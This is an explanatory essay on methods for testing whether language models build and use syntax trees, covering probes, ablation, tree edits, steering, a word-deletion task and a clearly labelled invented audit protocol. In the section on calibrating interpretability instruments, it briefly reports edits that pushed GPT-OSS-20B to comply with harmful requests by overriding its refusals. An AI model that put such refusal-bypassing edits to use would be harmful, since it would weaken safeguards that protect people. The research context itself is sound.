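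We could learn little about any one model from a zero correlation between probe scores and BLiMP scores, even if it were measured perfectly. Ten models could all rely completely on their trees but differ in vocabulary and in how easily a linear probe can read those trees. Vocabulary would then determine their BLiMP scores, and readability would determine their probe scores, so the two might not correlate at all. The study is still good evidence against using a probe score to predict how well a model handles grammar. Agarwal and colleagues add that because their results were mostly negative, they had no correlation whose causes they could investigate. But a model can depend on a structure without any such correlation, so interventions are still worth trying.

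### Editing a decoded tree

Ablation removes information from a model. If *P* is the projection onto the directions that a probe reads, ablation replaces each hidden state *h* with

*h*′ = (*I* − *P*)*h*

If the hidden state is (3, 2) and the probe reads only the first number, removing what the probe reads leaves (0, 2). The investigator then runs the remaining layers and checks whether the output changes.

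Counterfactual editing replaces one tree with another instead of deleting it. Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, started from BERT's hidden states *z* and adjusted them in many small steps:

*z*′ ← *z*′ − η ∇*L*(*p*(*z*′), *s*′)

Here *s*′ is the target tree, *p*(*z*′) is the probe's output for the edited states, *L* is the difference between the two, and η sets the step size. The probe and BERT's weights stay the same.

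Tucker and colleagues used ambiguous sentences with a blank, such as *The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling*. The missing word is *were* if she saw both of them falling, and *was* if *the dog* starts a new clause. They edited the hidden states towards the tree for each reading, one layer at a time. With a three-layer distance probe, editing towards the plural tree made plural verbs more likely than editing towards the singular tree did at layers 4 to 21 of BERT-large.

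The edits also worked on *When the dog scratched the vet ___ ran*, where an adverb such as *immediately* fits one tree and a new subject such as *she* fits the other. This helps rule out the possibility that the first result came from making the hidden states "more plural" without changing any tree. General damage can't easily explain either result, since two edits to the same hidden states moved the predictions in different directions, each consistent with its tree.

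This is fairly good evidence that BERT uses something like the decoded tree, at least in these two types of sentence. However, edits based on a probe for each word's depth in the tree had no consistent effect, and neither did any edits to a version of BERT trained further to answer questions. In one test sentence, *The smart women and rich men who were desperate bribed the judge*, the tree determines whether the women were desperate too. Editing the tree changed the answer less than the choice of layer did. Tucker and colleagues suggested that the question-answering model might not use the syntactic information that the probes detected.

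### When the model has a second copy

Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, reached a different conclusion about question answering. They suspected that the hidden states stored the same syntactic information in more than one place. Suppose a model stores "plural" as 1 in two places and predicts a plural verb whenever the sum is above 0.5. Deleting either copy leaves a sum of 1, so the prediction stays the same. An investigator who deletes only one copy would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the information.

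To check for redundancy, researchers split BERT's hidden states in half and estimated how much information each half contained about the depth of words in the syntax tree. The first half contained 2.2 units and the second 2.6, but the two together contained only 2.7, so most of the information was in both halves.

Their solution was a dropout probe. During training, it loses a random part of its input each time, so it has to learn to use every copy. Edits based on this probe change all the copies together. With dropout probes, depth edits also shifted BERT's predictions. Edits to the question-answering model changed its answers in all three sets of test sentences, though much more in one than in the others. Some of the improvement came from training the probes for longer, up to 100 passes through the data instead of 30.

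Dropout made the probes worse at recovering trees but more useful for changing the model's behaviour, which is another reason not to choose a probe by its tree score alone.

Editing the hidden states towards the correct tree also improved the question-answering model's answers on sentences like *The person saw the keys by the cabinet which were green*, where the verb shows that the keys were green. Improvement is better evidence than harm, because far more changes to a network damage it than make it more accurate.

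Two models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another showed no effect from the edits. On one set of ambiguous sentences, they always answered yes, and no edit moved the probability of any answer by more than 1%. In another test, one of the models was already 99% accurate, so giving it the correct tree could hardly have helped. These results don't settle whether the two models use syntax.

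The four subject-verb attention heads in GPT-2 that Timkey and Linzen studied may be another case of redundancy. They forced all four heads to attend only to *window* in *The woman by the window is*, then compared the probabilities of continuations such as *amused* and *dusty*. On their scale, 1 means the model behaves as if *woman* were the only noun, and 0 as if *window* were. The average score fell from 0.94 to 0.72, so the model still mostly treated *woman* as the subject.

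Redirecting four random heads instead had a larger effect in 12% of simulations, and in 3.5% when Timkey and Linzen compared probabilities for the whole vocabulary. The heads seem to contribute something, but other parts of the network can evidently supply the subject too. Timkey and Linzen also suggest that the heads may have been more important earlier in training.

### When any damage will do

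Ablation can also make unused structure look important, because a network may perform worse after almost any deletion. For example, in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer networks with one attention head per layer on nested brackets. Probes could recover both the depth of each bracket and the distances between brackets in the tree.

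Deleting the few directions that encoded the distances barely changed accuracy, but deleting the same number of random directions reduced it substantially. An investigator who saw only the second result, and believed the random directions encoded the tree, would have reported that the tree played a causal role.

To close a bracket, the networks relied on a single attention link to the most recent bracket still open. Blocking that link lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for a random link. A similar network trained on simple agreement sentences depended on the link from the verb to its subject. Blocking it reduced accuracy to chance in three of four training runs.

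Further experiments indicated that information about depth and distance helps the attention head find the right bracket, so it would be too strong to say that the network doesn't use it. Deleting this information would have had no effect if the head had already found the bracket. The result can therefore depend on where in the network an investigator intervenes.

### Agreement and fronted words

Some newer studies look for the mechanism behind one grammatical pattern instead of recovering a whole tree. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) traces subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1B to a small set of neurons and one attention head, which carries the subject's number to the position where the model predicts the verb. The study replaced parts of the model's activity with their average over many sentences, which disturbs a network less than setting them to zero. Replacing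 each subject's attention to itself in this way reduced the model's preference for the right verb by only 1.5%, so the explanation could leave that part out.

Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, studied sentences with a fronted word, like the questions in the phase experiment. *I know who the man liked* is complete, because *who* is the object of *liked*. *I know that the man liked* still needs an object, such as *him*. They copied part of a hidden state from one sentence into the other:

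*b*′ = *b* + [(*s* − *b*) · *a*] *a*

where *s* comes from the first sentence, *b* from the second, and *a* is a single direction. They trained *a* so that the second sentence would end as the first one does, which here means with a full stop instead of *him*.

A trained direction might work only on sentences like those used to train it. Boguraev and colleagues therefore trained directions on six constructions and tested them on a seventh, such as the one in *It was the boy that the man liked*. The directions worked much better on the new construction than on two control tasks, one of which was subject-verb agreement. Results were similar in Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters.

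These models seem to share a mechanism across constructions that linguists also group together. The mechanism may only be a marker meaning "a fronted word still needs its place", which doesn't require a nested tree. Directions trained on single-clause sentences transferred only weakly to two-clause sentences, where their effect dropped at the first verb and recovered towards the second. A grammar would treat the dependency as the same kind in both cases, but the first verbs in the longer sentences, such as *say* and *know*, were also of a kind absent from the training sentences.

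*Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) objects that trained interventions can overfit and that this study didn't test enough unfamiliar sentences. The held-out constructions partly address this objection, but all the sentences came from similar templates.

### Trees in a model's reasoning

*H-Probes* applies probes and ablation to trees that are not syntax trees. The prompt shows a small binary tree with numbered nodes, and the model must write the shortest path from one node to another. The study used three reasoning models, which write out their working before answering, and three chat models. The largest model of each kind had 14 billion parameters. Of these two, the reasoning model solved 89% of the problems and the chat model solved 18%.

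The probes used the hidden states at the nodes in the model's answer. One predicted the distance between two nodes in the tree, and the other predicted each node's depth. Both did better than the same probes with shuffled labels, so they weren't just fitting noise. They were also more accurate on problems that the model solved.

However, a probe could score well on distance by reading positions in the answer. On a shortest path, two nodes that are three places apart in the answer are also three edges apart in the tree. The shortcut would fail only on problems where the path visits several nodes and doubles back. Shuffling the labels breaks their link to both position and the tree, so it can't show which one the probe uses.

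Position might also explain why the distance probe still worked on deeper trees while the depth probe did worse. The depth probe's correlation with true depth was about 0.4 in the reasoning models, but on deeper trees it was only 0.2 to 0.3 in the largest one, even for problems that model solved. The study's own explanation is that depth requires a stable reference to the root, whereas distance can come from local relations between nodes.

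For the ablation, the researchers deleted the six directions that the two probes used in the largest reasoning model. This lowered accuracy more than deleting six random directions did, but only about as much as deleting the top six principal components of the model's written reasoning, the directions along which its hidden states vary most. Deleting the top six components at the nodes themselves lowered accuracy slightly more.

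The random baseline is too easy to beat. The probes' six directions all lie within the top ten principal components, so they necessarily carry much of the model's activity, while six random directions out of thousands carry very little. Deleting six random directions within those ten components would be a fairer comparison. The existing results show that the deleted directions matter, but not that they matter because they encode a tree.

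The results outside this task were mixed. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the researchers used a language model's judgments of which reasoning steps depended on which as the reference structure. Deleting the distance directions lowered accuracy on previously solved problems by 5.5 percentage points in the largest reasoning model, while deleting random directions lowered it by 2.7. In the largest chat model, the drops were 33.8 and 6.2 points. The researchers attribute the chat model's larger drop to its greater fragility, not to better tree structure.

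On 82 questions about common ancestors in trees from the HiBench test, the reasoning model originally got 33 right. After the researchers deleted the probe's directions, it got 17 of those 33 right, compared with 24 after a random deletion. But it also correctly answered 16 of the 49 questions it had originally missed, so its total accuracy didn't change. With so few questions, it is hard to tell whether the deletion removed a useful structure or only reshuffled the model's answers.

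### Readable but hard to steer

Steering, another kind of intervention, adds a vector to the hidden states to push the output in a chosen direction. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) compared reading the hidden states with steering them in six Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight stages of training. The tasks tested whether a model gave the designated answer despite distractions or prior habits, so the results apply to syntax only by analogy.

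By step 1,000, the first stage tested, a linear probe could read the relevant information almost perfectly in every model. The models' own answers improved much more slowly. Steering along the probe's direction had no significant effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and stage. It pushed the answers the wrong way in four combinations, all at early stages, and helped in only one.

According to the paper's subtitle, representations become readable "before they become causal". The results support the first half of that claim better than the second, because steering didn't work reliably even at the end of training. One success in 48 tests could easily be luck. The measurements were also noisier in larger models. In the two largest, the noise level was about 0.03, while the largest effect in the study was 0.016, so a small real effect there could have gone unnoticed. Xun found the same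 pattern in two OLMo 2 models, but it was weaker.

The probe's early success may reflect the prompts more than what the models had learned, since even random layers preserve much of their input. Probing the untrained models would have helped check this.

A study closer to grammar, *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026), had a similar result. Probes found syntactic information in the hidden states of a small Qwen3 model, but adding the probe's direction had no effect at any strength tested. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) suggests why this can happen. The features that a probe weighted most heavily overlapped only weakly with those that affected the model's behaviour, and changing features that only the probe relied on altered the probe's reading but not the model's behaviour.

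A probe finds the direction that best predicts the labels, but later layers may use the same information along a different direction. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) tested this by restricting probes to directions with a large influence on later layers. The probes' median accuracy fell slightly, from 93.8% to 90.4%, but steering improved by a median of 17% in Llama and 118% in Gemma. For syntax, the equivalent would be looking for a tree only in directions that affect the model's next-word predictions. If editing that tree still had no effect, that would be much better evidence that the model doesn't use it.

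## How could a developer's claim about a frontier model be checked?

Editing a syntax tree inside a model means changing the model's hidden states while it runs. When a frontier model's weights are private, only its developer can do this, so outsiders need another way to check the developer's claims about the structure the model has learned.

### What developers have claimed

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has made several claims about their internals. In April 2026 it reported on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where it publishes interpretability research, that it had found "representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5" and that "they causally influence its outputs". A month later it announced a method: "We train Claude to translate its internal state into natural language." *Language model mysteries revealed*, a short news item, summarises earlier claims from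 2025: Claude plans ahead when writing poetry, does mental arithmetic along parallel paths and uses a shared conceptual space for different languages. According to the item, Anthropic's methods captured only part of the model's computation.

None of these claims is about syntax trees, and no frontier developer seems to have published one that is. But the claim about emotions is a useful precedent. It has two parts: that something can be decoded, and that the model uses it. Testing the second part presumably required changing the model's internal state and watching the output. A developer could run the same kind of experiment to test a claim that its model builds syntax trees.

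### What each method needs

| Method | What it needs | Available to outsiders for a closed model? | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trees from attention weights | Attention weights | No | About 0.35 billion parameters (GPT-2 medium and similar models) |
| Trees from raw distances | Hidden states | No | 7 billion (Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B) |
| Trained probes | Hidden states and labelled trees | No | 27 billion (Chen and Chin) |
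| Tree projection | Hidden states, with control over attention | No | Small models with up to 10 layers |
| Interventions on syntax | Control over hidden states during a run | No | 27 billion (Chen and Chin) |
| Choosing between paired sentences | Word probabilities | Sometimes, in part | 8 billion (Agarwal and colleagues) |
| Word deletion | Answers | Yes | 70 billion (Llama 3), plus closed models of unknown size |

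Outsiders can use every method in the table on an open-weight model, but they usually can't see its training data or retrain it from a different random starting point. Providers of closed models sometimes return probabilities for a few likely next words, which is enough to compare *was* with *were* but not to score two whole sentences.

Methods that build syntax trees without training have been tested the least on large models. A claim that they can extract such trees from a frontier model would therefore go well beyond anything researchers have checked.

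### Trees from answers alone

The deletion task of Liu and colleagues is the only method that anyone can run on a closed model. The tester presents one shortened sentence as an example of John's "very special way of speaking" and asks how John would say a second sentence, without mentioning deletion. People and models both tend to produce well-formed sentences, which could look like knowledge of phrases, so the shortened example is usually an ungrammatical fragment, such as *she had*.

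The published study, *Active use of latent tree-structured sentence representation* (2025), had 372 human participants. Most of its sentences came from English and Chinese treebanks and were 4 to 15 words or Chinese characters long. The *Peer Review File* (2025), which contains the referees' reports and the replies to them, gives ChatGPT's results on two sets of these sentences. In the first set, the example always removed a noun phrase. In the second, it could remove any kind of phrase.

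| Share of answers that deleted a whole constituent | One example | Several examples (up to five) |
|---|---|---|
| English, noun phrases | 62% | 78% |
| English, any phrase | 55% | 70% |
| Chinese, noun phrases | 47% | 52% |
| Chinese, any phrase | 48% | 51% |

People often scored below 75% on treebank sentences too, but only a minority of their misses came from choosing the wrong phrase to delete. In 7% of the noun-phrase trials, people deleted a string of several words that was not a constituent. In another 17%, they added words, reordered them or left the sentence unchanged.

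Building trees this way takes many queries. Liu and colleagues tested ChatGPT on 60 English sentences, each paired with 354 different examples, for 21,240 queries in all, and on 60 Chinese sentences, each paired with 833. People could manage only 12 sentences per language, with 100 examples each.

ChatGPT was also more sensitive to wording than people. It sometimes added "uh" and "um" when the prompt attributed the shortened sentences to a man who had had a stroke. Anyone who repeats the test on a newer model should therefore use several prompts and record the exact model version. The code is public in y1ny's repository *Word Deletion Task*, but according to a note there, it doesn't fully match the published article.

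### Could word frequencies produce the same deletions?

As a Language Log reader pointed out, a preference for chunks of words that often occur together could produce much the same deletions. In a separate post there, Mark Liberman complained that the study mostly ignores how much constituent structure is implicit in word statistics.

The study's own data show that such statistics matter. In one set of sentences, each had a verb followed by a prepositional phrase. When the verb and preposition formed a common combination, such as *look at*, people and ChatGPT were more likely to keep the two together and delete only the noun phrase after them. This tendency correlated with the strength of the combination, at 0.44 for people and 0.56 for ChatGPT. A treebank gives all these sentences the same tree, so the tree can't explain this variation.

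The main defence is a test with meaningless sentences, such as *The obvious summer lies on the retrieval*. In the first version, ChatGPT refused to answer in more than a third of the English trials. A referee argued that "lexical cues are intertwined with whatever syntactic pattern might be at play", and the researchers agreed. They then ran a new version with an example more like the test sentence. ChatGPT answered most of the time and deleted a constituent in more than 70% of trials. The researchers also dropped a statement that the result confirmed a "primary reliance on syntactic structure".

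The new version weakens the objection, since *obvious summer* can't be a common phrase, but a model could still succeed with a simple rule based on word order. In the examples, the deleted phrase was always the object at the end, so *This boy needs your help* became *This boy needs*. A model could conclude that John stops after the verb. In the sentence about summer, this rule deletes *on the retrieval*, which is a complete phrase. The rule requires knowing which word is the verb, but nothing about nesting. It would also work on the matched sentences where ChatGPT deleted constituents 87% of the time in English.

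The treebank sentences are more varied, so this rule explains less there. The same referee objected that the study did not provide "a robust null hypothesis", because it counted every string outside the constituency tree as a non-constituent and ignored other accounts of sentence structure. In response, Liu and colleagues tested which properties best separated real deletions from random strings of neighbouring words. Whether a string was a constituent separated them better than its length or starting position did. It also worked better than two measures based on dependency trees, except for ChatGPT in Chinese, where those two did about as well. Length or starting position alone doesn't show whether a string runs to the end of the sentence, as many English constituents do. Random strings that all run to the end would be a harder baseline, much like the right-branching tree.

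They also trained a GPT-2 network from scratch on the deletion task. It needed about 100 examples to match ChatGPT on the noun-phrase set and about 500 to match people. This shows that the properties and positions of individual words aren't enough to learn the task from one example. The result is little help in judging cohesion, because the network's only information from ordinary text about which words occur together came from ready-made word vectors.

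A better test would use sentences in which a familiar pair of words crosses a phrase boundary. In *He told people power corrupts*, *people power* is a familiar pair, but the phrase is [power corrupts]. A model that deletes words by cohesion should tend to delete *people power*, and one that deletes by phrase should avoid doing so.

### Why these trees describe behaviour

In *John found the cat*, the nesting of [the cat] inside [found the cat] appears only when the investigator pools the trials. Each trial is a separate conversation, and a model could complete it by finding a single phrase, without representing the whole tree.

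Liu and colleagues define an actively used representation as one that can influence behaviour and be inferred from it. The deletions are good evidence of a representation in that sense. But very different internal processes can produce the same deletions, and they would all give the same pooled tree.

Two further results make it less certain which tree the deletions reveal. The first comes from ambiguous sentences. In *The guy caught the rat with a scar*, the rat has the scar, so [the rat with a scar] is a phrase. In *The guy caught the rat with a trap*, the guy sensibly used the trap to catch the rat, so [the rat with a trap] is not a phrase. Yet ChatGPT deleted the whole string after the verb slightly more often in the second sentence than in the first. The deletions may therefore not reflect the structure ChatGPT would use to understand the sentence.

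The second result concerns the trees ChatGPT produced when asked directly for a parse. They matched the treebank about as well as the deletion trees did, but explained ChatGPT's own deletions less well. A syntax tree drawn by a model is therefore weak evidence even about the model's behaviour, and may mainly show that the training text contained linguistics. One referee noted that ChatGPT can produce Penn Treebank-style brackets without any examples.

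During review, the paper's title changed from "latent constituency representation" to "latent tree-structured sentence representation". The researchers explained that they were contrasting trees of either kind with a plain sequence of words. The new claim is more modest and fits the Chinese results better.

### Checking the instrument first

Access to a model's internals creates a different problem, because a faulty measurement usually produces a believable number. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes six such failures from research on how models represent morality and decide to refuse requests. The research used four open-weight models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. None of the experiments concerned syntax, but several of the failures could easily occur when inducing syntax trees.

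One test checked whether a direction in OLMo-3's hidden states lay within a small "moral" subspace. At the point where the model decides whether to refuse, directions known to be moral scored between 0.40 and 0.47. The cut-off was 0.56, a score that only 5% of random directions exceed. The test couldn't detect moral content there even when it was present, so a low score for another direction was not evidence that it lacked moral content. A method for inducing trees would have the same problem if it found no phrases at a certain layer but would also have missed phrases that the investigator had deliberately put there.

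The cause was that the hidden states at that point varied in only a few directions. Reblitz-Richardson measured this with the participation ratio,

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

where each λ is the amount of variation along one independent direction. Ten directions with equal variation give a PR of 10, and a single dominant direction gives a PR close to 1. At OLMo-3's decision point the PR was 14.7, compared with 40 or more where the model reads the request.

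A second failure affects trees built from raw distances. In Qwen2.5-7B, one coordinate of the hidden state accounted for 59% of the variation, and in Llama-3.1-8B another accounted for 32%. The Qwen coordinate would also account for 59% of the average squared distance between two words picked at random, so an investigator who split sentences at the largest distance might mostly be measuring that coordinate. Rescaling every coordinate to the same spread raised the PR from 1.0 to 39 in Qwen and from 1.5 to 89 in Llama. But rescaling can also flatten real structure, so it is safest to report trees with and without it.

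Two other failures affect interventions:

- **No room to move.** An edit meant to make GPT-OSS-20B comply with harmful requests failed in all seven attempts, which looked like a firm commitment to refuse. A stronger series of edits, made to the model's reasoning text, succeeded in six of ten. Even before that, zero out of seven was compatible with a true success rate of up to about 43%.
- **Too late.** At layer 16, Llama seemed to resist being pushed away from refusal in a way that OLMo did not. The difference between the two models was 1.03 on the study's scale. At layer 12, before Llama had settled its decision, the difference fell to 0.26.

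An edit to a syntax tree could fail because the model already assigns the verb 99% probability, or because an earlier layer has already determined the verb.

Reblitz-Richardson recommends placing every measurement on a scale from a matched random baseline to a positive control, and calculating the smallest detectable effect before running the experiment. This advice is sensible, but all the evidence for it comes from one research programme, each failure appeared in only one or two models, and nobody knows how many failures the checks missed. One serious error in an earlier paper from the programme was found only through a fresh review of the published results.

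### A protocol, tried on an invented claim

Suppose a developer claims that its model, M, "organises every sentence into a tree of nested phrases and uses that tree when it writes". **The claim, the model and every number below are invented.** The italic line after each step gives the strongest conclusion the evidence supports so far.

The developer wouldn't have to release M's weights. Outsiders could write the code and keep the test sentences secret until the day of the test. The developer could then run the code and return only the distances between neighbouring words, which for a 20-word sentence would be 19 numbers per layer.

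The announcement combines three of the claims that need separate evidence: recovery without training, use and specificity. The outsiders and the developer agree on a testable version and on what would refute it. Trees built from M's hidden states should recover more phrases than simple baselines do, and moving a phrase boundary inside M should change its choice of verb as the new boundary predicts. The claim fails if M's trees recover no more phrases than trees built from a model with random weights or from word-pair counts, or if the edits affect the verb no more than random edits do.

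*M's developer has made a claim that evidence could refute.*

**Both sides agree on the layer and the metric in advance.** They choose layer 40 of M's 80, rescaled coordinates, the plain cutting procedure and sentence-level F1 without punctuation. Treebank sentences may be in M's training data, with or without their trees, so linguists annotate 2,000 newly written sentences. M's trees score 44 on these, and the highest possible score for binary trees is 85.

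*Trees built from one layer of M, chosen in advance, partly match the phrases in new English sentences.*

**The developer runs positive and negative controls.** Twenty copies of M with random weights score between 19 and 22, all below M's score, so *p* is 1/21, or just under 0.05. Random layers above M's trained embeddings score 27, word-pair counts 35 and right-branching trees 39. For the positive control, the developer trains a small model of the same design on text from a known grammar and checks that it has learned the deep phrases. The method's trees score 81 out of a possible 92 on this model, so a poor result on M wouldn't simply mean that the method can't detect learned syntax.

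*Training gave M's hidden states some phrase structure, and the layers add to what individual words reveal.*

**Report several metrics, by phrase type and sentence length.** The overall score hides a large difference between short and long phrases:

| Phrases recovered (invented) | M | Right-branching trees | Word-pair counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noun phrases | 63% | 24% | 48% |
| Prepositional phrases | 52% | 42% | 33% |
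| Verb phrases | 31% | 71% | 17% |
| Subordinate clauses | 38% | 68% | 15% |

Non-crossing precision is 58%, so many of the extra phrases contradict the reference trees. F1 falls from 57 on sentences of up to ten words to 33 on those with more than thirty. These results do not support the phrase "every sentence" in the announcement.

*M's hidden states mark many short English phrases, especially noun phrases, but the method doesn't recover most of the larger structure.*

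The developer can repeat the test across training runs and languages. Training a frontier model five times for this test is impractical, so the developer trains five small versions from different random starting points. They recover between 54% and 58% of noun phrases. This makes it less likely that the result depends on a lucky training run, although small versions can't establish whether that is true for M. M recovers 60% of noun phrases in German and 55% in Japanese, at least 14 percentage points more than word-pair counts in each language. In Chinese, it recovers 42%, compared with 41% for word-pair counts.

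*M's hidden states mark many noun phrases in English, German and Japanese, with no clear evidence of this in Chinese.*

To test new constructions, the outsiders write 500 English sentences like *He told people power corrupts*, in which the words of a familiar pair (*people power*) belong to different phrases. M's trees put the two words in separate phrases in 74% of these sentences, compared with 6% for trees built from word-pair counts. In another 500 sentences with long subjects, like *The old cat that chased mice slept*, M's trees recover the whole subject in only 22%.

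*In English, word-pair frequencies alone don't explain the noun phrases marked in M's hidden states, and the method usually misses subjects that contain a clause.*

The outsiders also intervene on M's hidden states, using sentences like *The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling*. They keep only sentences where M gives *was* and *were* similar probabilities, so that either can rise. Editing layer 40 so that *the boy and the dog* becomes a single phrase raises the probability of *were* by 18 percentage points. A hundred random edits of the same size, along directions in which the hidden states vary just as much, raise it by 5 points at most. The reverse edit raises the probability of *was* by 15 points. At layer 65 neither edit has any effect, presumably because earlier layers have already determined the verb.

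*In English sentences of this type, M's choice between "was" and "were" depends partly on noun-phrase boundaries at layer 40.*

That would be a discovery about M, but a much smaller one than the developer announced. The intervention also covers only one construction. To support the claim as originally worded, the developer would need similar results for verb phrases and clauses, as well as edits that move a large phrase together with the smaller phrases inside it.

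An outsider who could see only M's answers could give M the deletion task with the sentences about *people power*. If M deleted *power corrupts* far more often than *people power*, the outsider could conclude that M treats phrases as units in this task even when familiar word pairs favour a different grouping. Thousands more answers would make that conclusion more certain, but the outsider still wouldn't know what happens at layer 40.
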